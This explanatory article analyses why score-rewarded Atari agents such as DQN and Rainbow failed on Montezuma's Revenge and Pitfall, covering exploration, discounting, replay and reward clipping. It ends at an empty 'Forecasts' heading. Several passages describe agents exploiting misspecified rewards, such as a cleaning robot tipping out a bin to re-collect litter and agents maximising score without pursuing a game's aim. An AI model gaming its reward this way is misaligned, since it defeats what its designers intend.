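# Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall: why agents rewarded only with the game score failed, and what later successes showed about reward

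## The two games and how the agents were trained

Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall are platform games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s and the 1980s. In both, the player steers a human figure through a large world, one screen at a time, avoiding traps and animals and collecting valuables for points. Thirty years after their release, they became known in artificial-intelligence research as games that learning programs could not play.

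In 2013 the London company DeepMind published the deep Q-network, or DQN, a program that learned Atari games by trial and error. It received the screen image and changes in the score, but no instructions. By 2015 DeepMind had run it on 49 games and reported that its overall performance was comparable to a professional games tester's. But agents of this kind scored at or near zero on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, even after the equivalent of weeks of continuous play. Researchers have disagreed about why. Some think the agents explored badly, some think the score is too poor a training signal, and others think the agents lacked knowledge that any human player has before starting the game.

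### Montezuma's Revenge

Parker Brothers published the game in 1984, from a design by the teenage programmer Robert Jaeger. The player controls an explorer called Panama Joe in the chambers under an Aztec pyramid. Each chamber fills one screen, and walking off the edge of the screen leads into the next chamber. The versions for home computers had 99 rooms. The Atari 2600 cartridge, which is the one researchers use, is smaller: Hosu and Rebedea (2016), in *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay*, describe three levels of 24 rooms each. (The hobbyist site Pixelated Arcade counts 23 rooms. The research literature uses 24.)

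Much of the later argument turns on the first room. Joe starts on a platform near the top, with a locked door to his left and another to his right. A key hangs in plain view at the left of the screen, but no direct path leads to it. The player has to

1. climb down a ladder from the starting platform,
2. jump to a hanging rope, and from the rope to a ledge on the right,
3. climb down a second ladder to the floor,
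4. walk left across the floor and jump over a skull that rolls back and forth,
5. climb a third ladder and jump to the key.

The player scores nothing until Joe gets the key, which is worth 100 points. Joe must then return to the top of the room, where touching either door opens it, uses up the key and earns another 300 points. If he has a bad fall or touches the skull, he loses a life but no points, and reappears in the same room. He has five lives, by Hosu and Rebedea's count.

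The rooms beyond hold jewels, more keys, swords that kill monsters and torches that light the dark rooms. Each door opens only with a key of the same colour. A level ends in a treasure chamber, where Joe has a few seconds to grab jewels before he drops into the next level, according to the enthusiasts' site AtariProtos. A good player also has to remember which keys Joe has already taken elsewhere and which monsters he has killed, because the screen shows only the current room, the score, the lives left and the items he is carrying.

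### Pitfall

David Crane designed Pitfall for Activision, which released it in 1982. Its hero, Pitfall Harry, runs left or right through a jungle of 255 screens with 32 treasures. The treasures range in value from a money bag at 2,000 points to a diamond ring at 5,000. The player has 20 minutes and three lives.

Harry can jump, swing on vines and use ladders. He loses a life to quicksand, tar pits, swamps, fires, scorpions, cobras and crocodiles, while rolling logs and falls into holes only reduce his score. These point penalties are the main difference from Montezuma's Revenge, where the score never goes down.

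Harry also starts with 2,000 points, so that a clumsy player has something to lose. A learning agent gets no credit for these points because its reward is the change in the score. If it stands still for the whole 20 minutes, its total reward is zero. If it hits a few logs and finds no treasure, its total reward is negative, even though the score on the screen is still positive.

### Reinforcement learning

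Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, through the consequences of its actions, without showing it the right moves. The agent acts in an environment, here an emulator running the Atari game, and after each action receives a number called the reward. The early Atari agents had score-only reward, which means the reward was only the change in the game score since the last action. In Montezuma's Revenge, picking up the key gives 100, opening the door gives 300, and a step along the floor gives 0.

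The agent chooses its actions based on the state, a description of the situation it is in. The true state of an Atari game is the 128 bytes in the console's memory. DQN receives only the screen image, and a single frame doesn't show, for example, which way a skull is moving. DQN therefore uses the last four frames it has received as its state. These show the skull's direction, but not what happened three rooms ago.

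A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, or a probability to every action. Training looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, and "over time" needs a definition, because a reward now and a reward much later need not count the same. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced DQN, use the standard one, the discounted return:

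$$R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, r_{t'}$$

Here $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$, $T$ is the step when the game ends, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward at the present step counts in full, a reward one step later is multiplied by $\gamma$, a reward two steps later by $\gamma^2$, and so on.

An agent with score-only reward does not maximise the score exactly, because the discount factor $\gamma$ gives much more weight to rewards in the next few seconds. The usual setting in Atari work was 0.99, as in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), a refinement of DQN. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps away keeps 37 per cent of its value, and a reward 400 steps away, which is under half a minute of play, keeps less than 2 per cent. With $\gamma$ at 0.997, the reward 400 steps away would keep about 30 per cent. *Beyond The Rainbow*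 (2024), a paper on training strong Atari agents on a desktop computer, switched to 0.997 because under a lower discount factor even an agent that plays optimally does not collect the highest possible total.

### How DQN learns

DQN estimates how good each action is instead of storing a policy directly. The Q-value of an action $a$ in a state $s$, written $Q(s,a)$, is the discounted return the agent can expect if it takes $a$ now and plays as well as possible from then on. If the Q-values are correct, the agent can play well by always taking the available action with the highest value.

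The question is how to get correct Q-values without playing out every possible game. DQN relies on an identity that links each Q-value to those of the following state, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

In words, the value of an action is the reward it brings at once, plus the discounted value of the best action in the state $s'$ where it leads. (The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over whatever is random in the outcome, and the star marks the true values as against the agent's estimates.) The agent turns this into a learning rule. After each move it has a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, from which it computes a target,

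$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

and it then nudges its old estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards $y$, so as to shrink the squared difference between the two. If the move ended the game, the target is just $r$.

The target combines a real reward with a guess, which comes from the same estimates the agent is trying to improve. This works because real rewards spread backwards through the guesses. Suppose Joe stands one jump from the key, and the key counts as a reward of 1. Once the agent has made the jump, the target for jumping is 1. The move that brought Joe to that spot earned nothing itself, but its target is 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99, and the target for the move before that is about 0.98. With enough repetition, value spreads from the key back along the ladder and across the floor, until the agent rates every move on the route slightly higher than the moves that lead away from it. This can begin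 only after a jump has reached the key.

Atari games have far too many states for a table of Q-values, so DQN computes them with a neural network. Mnih and colleagues shrank each 210 × 160 colour picture to an 84 × 84 grey one, stacked four of these, and fed them to a network with one output for each possible action. Montezuma's Revenge has 18 actions, because the joystick has nine positions and the button can be pressed or not in each. The network computes all values with one set of weights, so training on one screen also changes the values for screens that look similar, which can make those values more or less accurate.

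Four further settings matter for these two games.

The agent stores every move in a replay buffer as a record of four things (state, action, reward, next state) and trains on small random batches of these records. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, the buffer holds the last million records, about eighteen and a half hours of play, and the agent draws 32 at a time. Random draws let the agent use each record many times, and they break up the long runs of near-identical frames that would otherwise unbalance the training. Mnih and colleagues acknowledged a weakness in this method, which is that it ignores how important a record is. The agent is equally likely to draw any record, and new records replace old ones regardless of what they contain.

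DQN uses epsilon-greedy exploration. It takes a random action with probability epsilon and otherwise takes the action it currently rates highest. The random actions let it find out whether another action is better. In the 2013 paper, epsilon started at 1, which means purely random play, fell steadily to 0.1 over the first million frames and stayed there. The agent has no other way of exploring, and it doesn't record which rooms it has visited or favor new ones.

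Scores vary widely between games. A point in Pong is worth 1, and a diamond ring in Pitfall is worth 5,000. To use the same learning settings for every game, Mnih and colleagues used **reward clipping**, which turned every positive reward into +1 and every negative reward into −1 during training and left zeros unchanged. They acknowledged that this might hurt performance, since the agent could no longer tell a large reward from a small one.

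**Frames and decisions.** The console draws 60 frames a second. DQN normally chooses an action every fourth frame, and the emulator repeats that action in between, so the agent makes 15 decisions a second. The "steps" in the formulas above are decisions, but papers usually give training length in frames. The 200 million frames that became a common training budget equal 50 million decisions, or about 39 days of continuous play. Anyone who confuses the two units will misjudge the number of steps to a reward by a factor of four.

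### Three ways a score can fail as a reward

When an agent trained on a score plays badly, "the score was a bad reward" can refer to at least three different problems, which need different fixes.

The reward may be *misspecified*, meaning that the behaviour that earns the most is not the behaviour the designer wants. For example, if a cleaning robot earns a point for each piece of litter it picks up, its best plan is to tip out the bin and pick the litter up again. The robot is learning correctly, and a better learner would find this plan sooner.

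A *sparse* reward is zero on almost every step, so most experience carries no information about which actions were good. The best-scoring behaviour may be exactly what the designer hoped for, but the agent never gets near it. Twenty minutes of Pitfall are 18,000 decisions, and the jungle contains 32 treasures, so even a flawless player earns a positive reward on roughly one decision in 560. In Breakout, by contrast, the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball and earns a reward for every brick. Hosu and Rebedea point out that an agent that does nothing in Breakout or Pong soon loses the game or gives away points, and so learns to move, whereas in Montezuma's Revenge it can stand on the starting platform without penalty.

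How sparse the rewards are depends on the player as well as the game. A player who knows the route reaches the first reward in Montezuma's Revenge early in every game, while one who presses buttons at random may play for a week without reaching it.

A *deceptive* reward gives early signals that lead an agent away from the behaviour that earns the most in the end. Pitfall looks like a case of this too. A beginner who runs through the jungle hits logs and falls into holes, losing points each time, well before reaching any treasure. Judging from that experience, the best policy is to stand still and score zero. An agent has to keep exploring despite these losses to find the treasures, and one that learns quickly from its early experience will soon stop looking.

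The three problems differ in how exploration affects them. Better exploration makes a misspecified reward more harmful, because the agent finds the unwanted behaviour sooner. If the reward is merely sparse, wider search may be enough. If the reward is deceptive, the agent must search widely and also keep going when its score drops. A game can have more than one of these problems, and whether its score is misspecified depends on the designer's aim. The score is correct by definition if the aim is a high score, but it is only a proxy, and possibly a poor one, if the aim is an agent that plays like a competent person.

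The dispute over Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall is about which of the three applies. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) attributes the near-zero average scores on Montezuma's Revenge to its sparse reward. Hosu and Rebedea mostly agree, and blame epsilon-greedy exploration for never reaching the first points. On this reading, the score itself needs no correction. Others answer that the score rewards almost nothing a good player does, so it leaves out too much of what the designer wants, and people should supply the rest. This is closer to saying that the reward is misspecified. Hosu and Rebedea also observe that people who have never seen the game already know what ladders, keys and doors are for, so they don't explore at random even in the first minute. This observation fits neither reading very well. If that knowledge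 is what separates people from DQN, the sparseness of the reward is due at least as much to the agent's ignorance as to the game.

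## Why agents trained on the score stayed near zero

DeepMind's 2015 test of DQN covered 49 games, and Montezuma's Revenge was its worst result relative to the human tester. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* reports average scores on the game of 0.00 for DQN after training on 200 million frames, 0.00 for a program that pressed buttons at random, and 4,366.7 for the human tester. Researchers added Pitfall when they widened the test set to 57 games, and DQN's average on it was below zero.

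The scores below come from two papers that used the larger set. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) tried a different network inside DQN, and *Rainbow* (2017), by Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, combined six improvements to DQN in a single agent. Both papers tested agents from two kinds of start. With ordinary starts, the game begins as usual, after up to 30 idle moves that vary the opening slightly. With human starts, it begins at a point taken from a human expert's game, and only points earned after that count.

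| Player | Montezuma's Revenge, ordinary starts | Montezuma's Revenge, human starts | Pitfall, ordinary starts | Pitfall, human starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.0 | 25.0 | −229.4 | −348.8 |
| Human tester | 4,753.3 | 4,182.0 | 6,463.7 | 5,998.9 |
| DQN | 0.0 | 47.0 | −286.1 | −113.2 |
| Double DQN | 0.0 | 42.0 | −29.9 | −186.7 |
| Dueling DQN | 0.0 | 22.0 | 0.0 | −46.9 |
| Noisy DQN | 0.0 | 55.0 | −18.2 | −154.4 |
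| Distributional DQN | 367.0 | 130.0 | −2.1 | −342.8 |
| A3C | not reported | 67.0 | not reported | −78.5 |
| Rainbow | 384.0 | 154.0 | 0.0 | −37.6 |

Double DQN corrects DQN's tendency to overestimate the value of actions. The dueling version estimates how good a situation is separately from how much each action adds to it. Noisy DQN explores by adding random noise to its network instead of using epsilon-greedy, and Distributional DQN predicts the range of possible returns rather than their average. A3C, from *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), instead learns a policy directly while playing many copies of the game in parallel.

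The table has no ordinary-start score for A3C, but Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa (2017) ran it on Montezuma's Revenge in *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning*. After 72 hours and more than 200 million frames, A3C scored a constant 0 and tended to make moves that killed the player's character, Joe, almost immediately.

Rainbow was a much stronger agent than DQN. On a scale where random play counts as 0 and the human tester's score as 100 per cent, its median score over the 57 games was 223 per cent, against 79 per cent for DQN. Yet it scored only 384 points on Montezuma's Revenge, about 8 per cent of the human score, and 0 on Pitfall. These figures are somewhat generous, because Hessel and colleagues tested the best version of the agent saved during training.

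### Reaching the first reward

An agent can't learn from a reward it has never received. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, write the chance of getting the first key by random play as a product of five chances:

$$P(\text{key}) = P(\text{ladder 1}) \times P(\text{rope}) \times P(\text{ladder 2}) \times P(\text{skull}) \times P(\text{ladder 3})$$

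They don't give probabilities for the five obstacles. If the chance of passing each were one in ten, one attempt in 100,000 would succeed, and a sixth obstacle of the same difficulty would make it one in a million.

The general rule has the same form. If a reward needs $N$ correct decisions in a row, and a random player gets each one right with probability $p$, the chance of success is

$$p^N = e^{-N \ln(1/p)},$$

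which falls exponentially as $N$ grows. The player needs $1/p^N$ attempts on average. Salimans and Chen illustrate this with a toy problem, a walk along a cliff edge with two actions, one of which takes the agent a step forward while the other sends it over the edge and back to the start. The only reward is at the far end. Here $p$ is one half, so a walk of 10 steps takes about a thousand attempts, one of 20 steps about a million, and one of 40 steps about a trillion. Making the walk twice as long squares the number of attempts.

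The first room is more forgiving than the cliff, because many different sequences of button presses lead to the key and a wrong move in the middle of the floor usually only wastes time. Salimans and Chen estimate that random play in Montezuma's Revenge earns a reward about once every half a million steps. If a step is one decision, that is about nine hours of play. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* reports an average score of 0.00 for a random player, which is unsurprising because its test consisted of a hundred five-minute games, or at most 450,000 decisions.

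DQN trains for much longer than nine hours, but it plays mostly at random only near the beginning, because epsilon falls from 1 to 0.1 over the first million decisions. Even completely random play should find only about two rewards in that time, compared with about 100 over all fifty million decisions.

After that, DQN usually takes the action it rates highest. But if no move has ever earned a reward, the correct value of every action is zero as far as the agent's experience goes, and the differences between its ratings are only errors in the network. It may walk Joe off the same ledge for hours, since losing a life doesn't lower the score. DQN and its variants also treat a lost life as the end of the game during training, so the target for a fatal move is 0, the same as for a safe one. A3C doesn't use Q-values, but it has the same problem. It adjusts its policy in proportion to the reward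 it collects, and a reward of zero doesn't make any move more likely than another. The quick deaths that Kaplan and colleagues saw are about what one would expect.

The remaining random actions don't help much. With epsilon at 0.1 and 18 actions, the chance of randomly taking one particular action at a given step is 0.1/18, or 1 in 180. For two particular actions in a row it is 1 in 32,400, and for three, 1 in 5.8 million. Epsilon-greedy is good at testing a single different move, but Joe needs a long run of different moves. Hessel and colleagues call this the main limitation of epsilon-greedy and use Montezuma's Revenge as their example.

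The human starts offer a rough check on this explanation. They put Joe at points along an expert's route, some presumably much closer to a reward, and random play then averages 25 points instead of 0. DQN's 47 is only slightly better. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, three versions of A3C score between 41 and 67 on the same test. So part of the difficulty really is distance. (Salimans and Chen built their training method on this, starting the agent right in front of the key and gradually moving the start back.)

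Distributional DQN fits this explanation less well. It averaged 367 points from ordinary starts, even though it had little random exploration. Hessel and colleagues had their agents without network noise explore with epsilon-greedy and cut epsilon to 0.01 within the first 250,000 frames, much faster than in the original DQN. The agent must have reached the key at some point and learned from it. Finding the first reward this way is unlikely at any given moment but possible over 200 million frames. The score therefore also depends on how the agent learns from its first few successes.

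### Learning from a few successes

Suppose DQN does stumble on the key. The successful jump goes into the replay buffer as one record among a million. The agent trains on 32 randomly drawn records after every fourth decision (decision, not frame), and each new decision pushes out the oldest record. The jump therefore stays in the buffer for the next million decisions, in which the agent makes

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{4} \times 32 = 8{,}000{,}000$$

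draws. That is 8 draws per record on average. The agent trains on the jump about eight times in eighteen and a half hours of play, and then the record is gone. In the same period it makes nearly eight million draws of records in which nothing happened.

Eight draws might be enough to learn that jumping at the top of the ladder is good. But the agent also has to learn how to get there, and value spreads back from the key only one decision at a time.

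The agent draws any given record about once every 125,000 decisions. If it stored its Q-values in a simple table, value would move back about one decision in that time. In the million decisions before the record of the jump disappears, value would move back about eight decisions, or roughly half a second of play. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that a single draw is enough to correct an estimate, whereas DQN changes its estimates by small amounts.

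The table is only a rough model of DQN's network. Training the network on the jump can also raise its estimates for other positions near the top of the ladder, so value may spread much faster than one decision per draw. But the agent also trains on thousands of similar-looking moments that led to no reward, and these lower the estimates again. It isn't obvious which effect is stronger.

Knowing the last half-second of the route helps only when Joe is already near the key. Random play rarely gets him there, so the agent rarely has a chance to use what it has learned and reach the key again before it forgets the first success.

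Two components of Rainbow address this directly. Prioritised replay draws records more often when the agent's estimate for them is far off, so a record with a surprising reward is replayed much more often than one of an uneventful walk along the floor. Multi-step learning adds up the real rewards of three successive decisions before relying on an estimate, so value spreads back three decisions at a time. Hessel and colleagues removed each component of Rainbow in turn and found these two the most important. The full agent did better in 53 of the 57 games than it did with either one removed.

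The two components don't explain the results on this game, however. Double DQN with prioritised replay scored 0.0 on Montezuma's Revenge, while Distributional DQN scored 367 with neither. Prioritised replay can only repeat a success the agent has already had. The published scores don't show how often each agent reached the key in training, so it is hard to tell an agent that never reached it from one that did and then forgot how.

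### Rewards far in the future

Even a perfect learner with DQN's discount factor would care little about distant rewards. A reward 1,000 decisions away, a little over a minute of play, is multiplied by

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004.$$

The agent's choices depend on the differences between action values, which are smaller still. Suppose the next reward is $d$ decisions away and the agent wastes one. The reward then comes one decision later, and the loss is

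$$0.99^{d} - 0.99^{d+1} = 0.01 \times 0.99^{d}.$$

At a distance of 100 steps, this gap is about 0.004, and at 1,000 steps it is about 0.0000004. A network would need extremely precise value estimates to detect that the wasted move was worse. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that in Seaquest, another Atari game, the best and second-best actions differed by about 0.04 on average, while the values were around 15. Even there, small amounts of noise could change the order of the actions. Values in Montezuma's Revenge are much smaller than in Seaquest, and the errors may be smaller too, but the gap at 1,000 steps is about 90,000 times narrower than Seaquest's and probably too small for a network of this kind to detect.

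Discounting has no effect until an agent has received a reward, so it doesn't explain why the agents failed to find the first key. It matters later in Montezuma's Revenge, when Joe picks up a key that fits a door several rooms away, and throughout Pitfall, where a perfect player collects one of the 32 treasures every 560 decisions on average. A treasure that far away keeps about a third of one per cent of its value.

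### Stopping at the first door

The first key is worth 100 points and the first door 300, so an agent that gets both and nothing else scores 400. Rainbow's average of 384 is what 200 test games would give if the agent scored 400 in 192 of them and zero in the other eight. Distributional DQN's 367 would result from 183 games at 400 points, two at 100 and fifteen at zero. Other mixtures could give the same averages, so this is a guess, but both agents had probably learned to open one door and got no further.

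This could happen because the agent has never earned anything in the room behind the door, and it again has to find a long sequence of correct moves by accident. This time it explores less. At an epsilon of 0.01, the chance of one particular random action is 1 in 1,800 per decision. Rainbow uses noise in the network instead of epsilon, but training can reduce the effect of that noise. Reducing it now helps the score, because a random move on the way to the key may kill Joe before the agent collects the reward. The agent also has to get through the whole first room before each attempt at the second.

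These first points lie on the way to the later ones, so they don't make the reward deceptive. The agent goes in the right direction but stops early. Learning to open the first door wouldn't hinder it if it kept trying new things afterward.

Rainbow's score drops to 154 from human starts, which are points taken from a human expert's play. Hessel and colleagues treat such a gap as a measure of how closely an agent has fitted its own usual routes. On that reading, Rainbow would have learned one path through the first room rather than how to climb and jump in general. The drop is weak evidence for this, though, because some human starts may come after the expert has taken the key, leaving fewer easy points to collect.

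### Standing still in Pitfall

A beginner at Pitfall gets plenty of feedback, nearly all of it negative. Random play averages −229.4 points, while an agent that does nothing scores 0, which is 3.4 per cent of the way from random play to the human tester's score. Since doing nothing scores better than the agent's first attempts, an agent that learns from those attempts will tend towards doing nothing.

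Rainbow and the dueling agent both averaged exactly 0.0. The agents probably stood still or stayed somewhere harmless, since the gains and losses of an agent that ran through the jungle would be unlikely to cancel out exactly over 200 games. This is an inference from the scores, as neither paper describes what Harry was doing.

The Q-values show why an agent would get stuck there. After a few collisions with logs, its Q-value for running falls below its Q-value for standing, which is correctly about zero. To raise the value of running, the agent would have to run past several hazards and reach a treasure, and epsilon-greedy almost never produces such a run while standing has the higher Q-value. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) describes the class of problems that includes both games as having "very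 infrequent or deceptive feedback", and Pitfall's feedback is both.

Not every agent learned to stand still. DQN's −286.1 is worse than random play, and overrated actions are one possible reason. DQN builds each target from the highest of its estimates for the next state, and when the estimates contain random errors, the highest one is usually too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* works out a simple case. If $m$ actions are all equally good and the errors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest estimate is too high by

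$$\frac{m-1}{m+1}$$

on average. For 18 actions this is about 0.9, nearly as much as the agent would get for a treasure after reward clipping. An agent with errors of that size could go on running towards rewards that don't exist. Double DQN reduces the problem by choosing the action with one copy of the network and rating it with another, and its score on Pitfall is much better, at −29.9. But from human starts the order reverses, with −113.2 for DQN and −186.7 for Double DQN, so overrating can't be the whole explanation.

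Learning to stand still also seems to help little from unfamiliar positions. In Pitfall, Distributional DQN lost only 2.1 points per game from ordinary starts, but 342.8 from human starts, about as many as random play. It had apparently learned to avoid hazards only near its usual starting point.

### What clipping did to the score

Because of reward clipping, these agents trained on an altered version of the score. In Pitfall, a treasure worth thousands of points added only as much reward as one collision with a log took away. This changes which behaviour is best for a player who makes mistakes.

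In Pitfall, suppose Harry loses 100 points six times and then finds the diamond ring, worth 5,000. The score rises by 4,400, but the agent receives clipped rewards of −1 for each loss and +1 for the ring. These total −5, so training discourages the agent from repeating the trip.

Discounting makes this worse, because the losses usually come first. Take a shorter trip, in which Harry loses 100 points after 20 decisions and then has some chance of finding a 2,000-point money bag after 200. If he doesn't find it, he gets nothing more. Standing still earns 0, so the trip is worth making only if the chance of finding the bag is high enough:

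| Reward | Without discounting | With a discount factor of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Real points | above 5 per cent | above 31 per cent |
| Clipped rewards | never; certainty only breaks even | never |

With real points and no discounting, the trip pays off if it succeeds more than one time in twenty. A beginner might manage that. With clipping, the treasure at best cancels out the collision, and once discounting shrinks the treasure as well, even a certain success leaves the agent worse off than standing still:

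$$-0.99^{20} + 0.99^{200} \approx -0.82 + 0.13 = -0.69$$

The clipped reward penalizes the clumsy attempts through which an agent might improve. A flawless player would still collect treasures under this reward, since a treasure without a collision is worth +1 minus the discount, but no agent starts out flawless.

Clipping weakens Pitfall as evidence about the score, because the agents were trained on a distorted version that was misspecified for a clumsy player in a way the real score was not. They might still have failed without clipping, since they would still have had to find the treasures. Hessel and colleagues kept clipping so they could compare Rainbow fairly with earlier agents. They point to Pop-Art, a method that rescales rewards automatically and performs about as well without clipping.

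Clipping did less harm in Montezuma's Revenge. The score never goes down in that game, so clipping can't make heading for the key look worse than standing on the platform. Clipping does make a 300-point door count the same as a 100-point key, which may affect what an agent does once it can reach both, but this didn't cause DQN's score of zero.

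## How the games became the standard test of exploration

Before Atari games, researchers often tested reinforcement learning on small control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart or getting an underpowered car up a hill. The agent received a few numbers, such as positions and speeds, instead of a picture. *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (Justesen, Bontrager and colleagues, 2017), a survey of the field, reports that video games had largely replaced these problems, which had become too easy for newer methods.

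In 2013, Marc Bellemare and three colleagues published the Arcade Learning Environment, or ALE, which made the Atari games available for this work. It is software built on Stella, an emulator of the Atari 2600. A learning program sends it a joystick action and gets back the screen image, the score and, if the researcher allows it, the contents of the console's memory. Every game works through the same interface, so researchers can run one agent on dozens of games without rewriting it. Companies had designed the games for people to play, so no researcher could have shaped them to suit a particular method.

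The number of games in use grew quickly, from seven in the first DQN paper to the usual 57 by the end of 2015. (The ALE itself offered slightly more. Bellemare and colleagues trained agents on 60 games in 2016.)

In symbols, an agent's percentage on the scale from random play to the human tester is

$$100 \times \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

DQN's zero per cent on Montezuma's Revenge in 2015 made the game an obvious target for anyone who thought DQN explored badly.

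Papers usually summarized progress as the median percentage over all games, however, which hid the problem. The median of 57 games is the score on the 29th when they are ranked by score, so an agent can score zero on the 28 lowest-ranked games without lowering it. Someone working on exploration could solve Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall and hardly change the median, so it made sense to report such games separately.

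### Sorting the games by difficulty

Bellemare and colleagues drew up a list of such games in 2016. They first asked whether local exploration, such as epsilon-greedy, is enough to find a high-scoring policy. If it is, they called the game easy, and otherwise hard. They then split each group in two:

| Group | What puts a game there | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, played as intended | Epsilon-greedy finds a good policy that pursues the game's stated aim | Boxing, Asterix and others |
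| Easy, with a score exploit | Epsilon-greedy finds a way to maximise the score without achieving the game's stated aim | Kung-Fu Master, Seaquest and others |
| Hard, dense reward | Epsilon-greedy isn't enough, but points come often | Alien, Amidar, Bank Heist, Frostbite, H.E.R.O., Ms. Pac-Man, Q*bert, Surround, Wizard of Wor, Zaxxon |
| Hard, sparse reward | Epsilon-greedy isn't enough, and points are rare | Freeway, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall, Private Eye, Solaris, Venture |

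None of the seven games in the first DQN paper is in the bottom row.

Games with a score exploit have a misspecified reward, at least for a designer who wants the agent to play properly. Bellemare and colleagues described the resulting behaviour as optimal from the ALE's perspective but uninteresting to humans, though they didn't use this distinction in their experiments. The table has no separate category for deceptive rewards, so it lists Pitfall with Montezuma's Revenge.

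The authors called the table rough, and it fits their own results only loosely. They named ten games in which DQN failed to score at least 50 per cent better than random play. Only three of these, Gravitar, Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, are in the hard and sparse group. The ten also include Skiing, which the table lists as easy to explore, so an agent can fail for reasons other than exploration. The table lists Freeway as hard, but DQN averaged about 30 points in it using only epsilon-greedy exploration. The player steers a chicken across a busy road and scores by reaching the other side, which an agent can do by holding the joystick up.

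### Why Montezuma's Revenge drew most of the papers

Freeway was a poor test of exploration because an agent might succeed by settling on one direction. Pitfall had the opposite drawback, since exploring could lower an agent's score. When Bellemare and colleagues gave A3C an exploration bonus, which is extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, its average score in Pitfall fell from −8.83 to −155.97. The agent may well have seen more of the jungle, but it lost points on the way. In Montezuma's Revenge, the same bonus raised the average from 0.06 to 142.50.

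That gain is small compared with the human tester's average, but it is easy to interpret. Neither random play nor standing still earns anything in Montezuma's Revenge, so any sizeable average means the agent has learned something. In Pitfall, by contrast, an agent can beat random play just by standing still.

Researchers can also measure progress in Montezuma's Revenge without the score, by counting the rooms an agent has entered. Each level has 24 rooms, arranged in a pyramid with rows of three, five, seven and nine. Joe starts in the middle of the top row, and the level ends when he reaches the room at the left end of the bottom row. The console stores the current room's number in one byte of memory. Bellemare and colleagues read that byte throughout training, without showing it to the agent, and mapped every room the agent had entered. After 50 million frames, DQN had entered two rooms,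 and a version with an exploration bonus had entered 15. This comparison is easy to understand, and it includes progress through rooms where the agent picks up nothing.

But a room count can overstate what an agent can do. The map includes every room the agent entered even once in training, not just those it could reach in every game. According to the paper's main text, the agent "consistently navigates through 15 rooms", but the map alone doesn't show that it did so consistently.

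The game tests memory as well as exploration. Justesen and colleagues used it as their example of an arcade game that needs long-term planning, because the player has to remember things that are no longer on the screen. An agent that explores well might therefore still fail in the later rooms because it has no memory. Memory matters less in the first room, where nearly everything Joe needs is in view.

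### What a score means under different rules

Two agents with the same score may have learned very different things, depending on how the researchers ran the game. The main difficulty is that the ALE was originally deterministic, so the same button presses from the same start always produced the same game. An agent could memorize a fixed list of presses for the first room of Montezuma's Revenge and fetch the key every time without using the picture. It would earn full points for the key, but the list would be useless if the skull began rolling a moment later.

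In its 2015 test, DeepMind tried to prevent this by starting each game with a random number of idle moves, called no-op starts. The skull in the first room is therefore in a different place when Joe starts to move. But this gives only about 30 different openings, and everything after the opening is still deterministic. An agent could memorise a list of moves for each opening, or wait until the skull reaches a familiar position and then start the list it knows. Human starts are a harder test because the agent may never have reached the starting positions itself.

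Sticky actions add randomness throughout the game. On every frame, the emulator uses the agent's chosen action with probability $1-p$ and otherwise repeats the previous frame's action. Bellemare and colleagues used this rule in 2016, with the ALE's default of $p = 0.25$. Machado and colleagues argued for making it standard in 2018, under the name sticky actions.

A memorised list soon gets out of step under this rule. Suppose it contains $n$ changes of action, such as from walking to jumping. The chance that all of them take effect on exactly the intended frame is

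$$(1-p)^n = 0.75^n,$$

which is about 6 per cent for 10 changes and 0.3 per cent for 20. Not every delay is fatal, because a jump that starts one frame late may still clear the skull. But the delays add up, and an agent that ignores the screen can't correct for them.

Sticky actions make memorising much less useful but do little harm to an agent that watches the screen. The agent holds each action for four frames, so a new action has no effect only if the emulator repeats the old one on all four. The chance of that is $0.25^4$, or 1 in 256.

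Scores also depend on whether a lost life counts as the end of the game during training, as it did for DQN. Bellemare and colleagues found that this rule did harm in Montezuma's Revenge. They trained A3C with an exploration bonus for 200 million frames under each combination of rules and reported these average scores:

| | Lost life ends the game in training | Lost life doesn't end the game |
|---|---|---|
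| Sticky actions | 142.50 | 1,127.05 |
| Deterministic | 273.70 | 273.70 |

With sticky actions, the average score rose eightfold when losing a life no longer counted as the end of the game, and the best score rose from 500 to 3,600. The authors attribute the gain to the large difference between losing a life and starting a new game. An agent that treats death as the end never learns the value of what Joe can still do with his remaining lives.

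The bottom row of the table is less convincing. Its two deterministic averages agree to the second decimal place, which is unlikely for two separate training runs, so one of them may be a copying error. It is therefore unclear whether the rule on lives matters in the deterministic game. Still, the top row shows that a score of 1,000 in one paper and 150 in another may reflect different rules rather than different agents.

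Researchers also have to say what information the agent received. The ALE can give an agent the console's memory, which includes the room number, and an agent with this number can much more easily tell new places from old ones. Later comparisons therefore separate agents with this kind of domain knowledge from agents that receive only the screen image.

### Forecasts about the games

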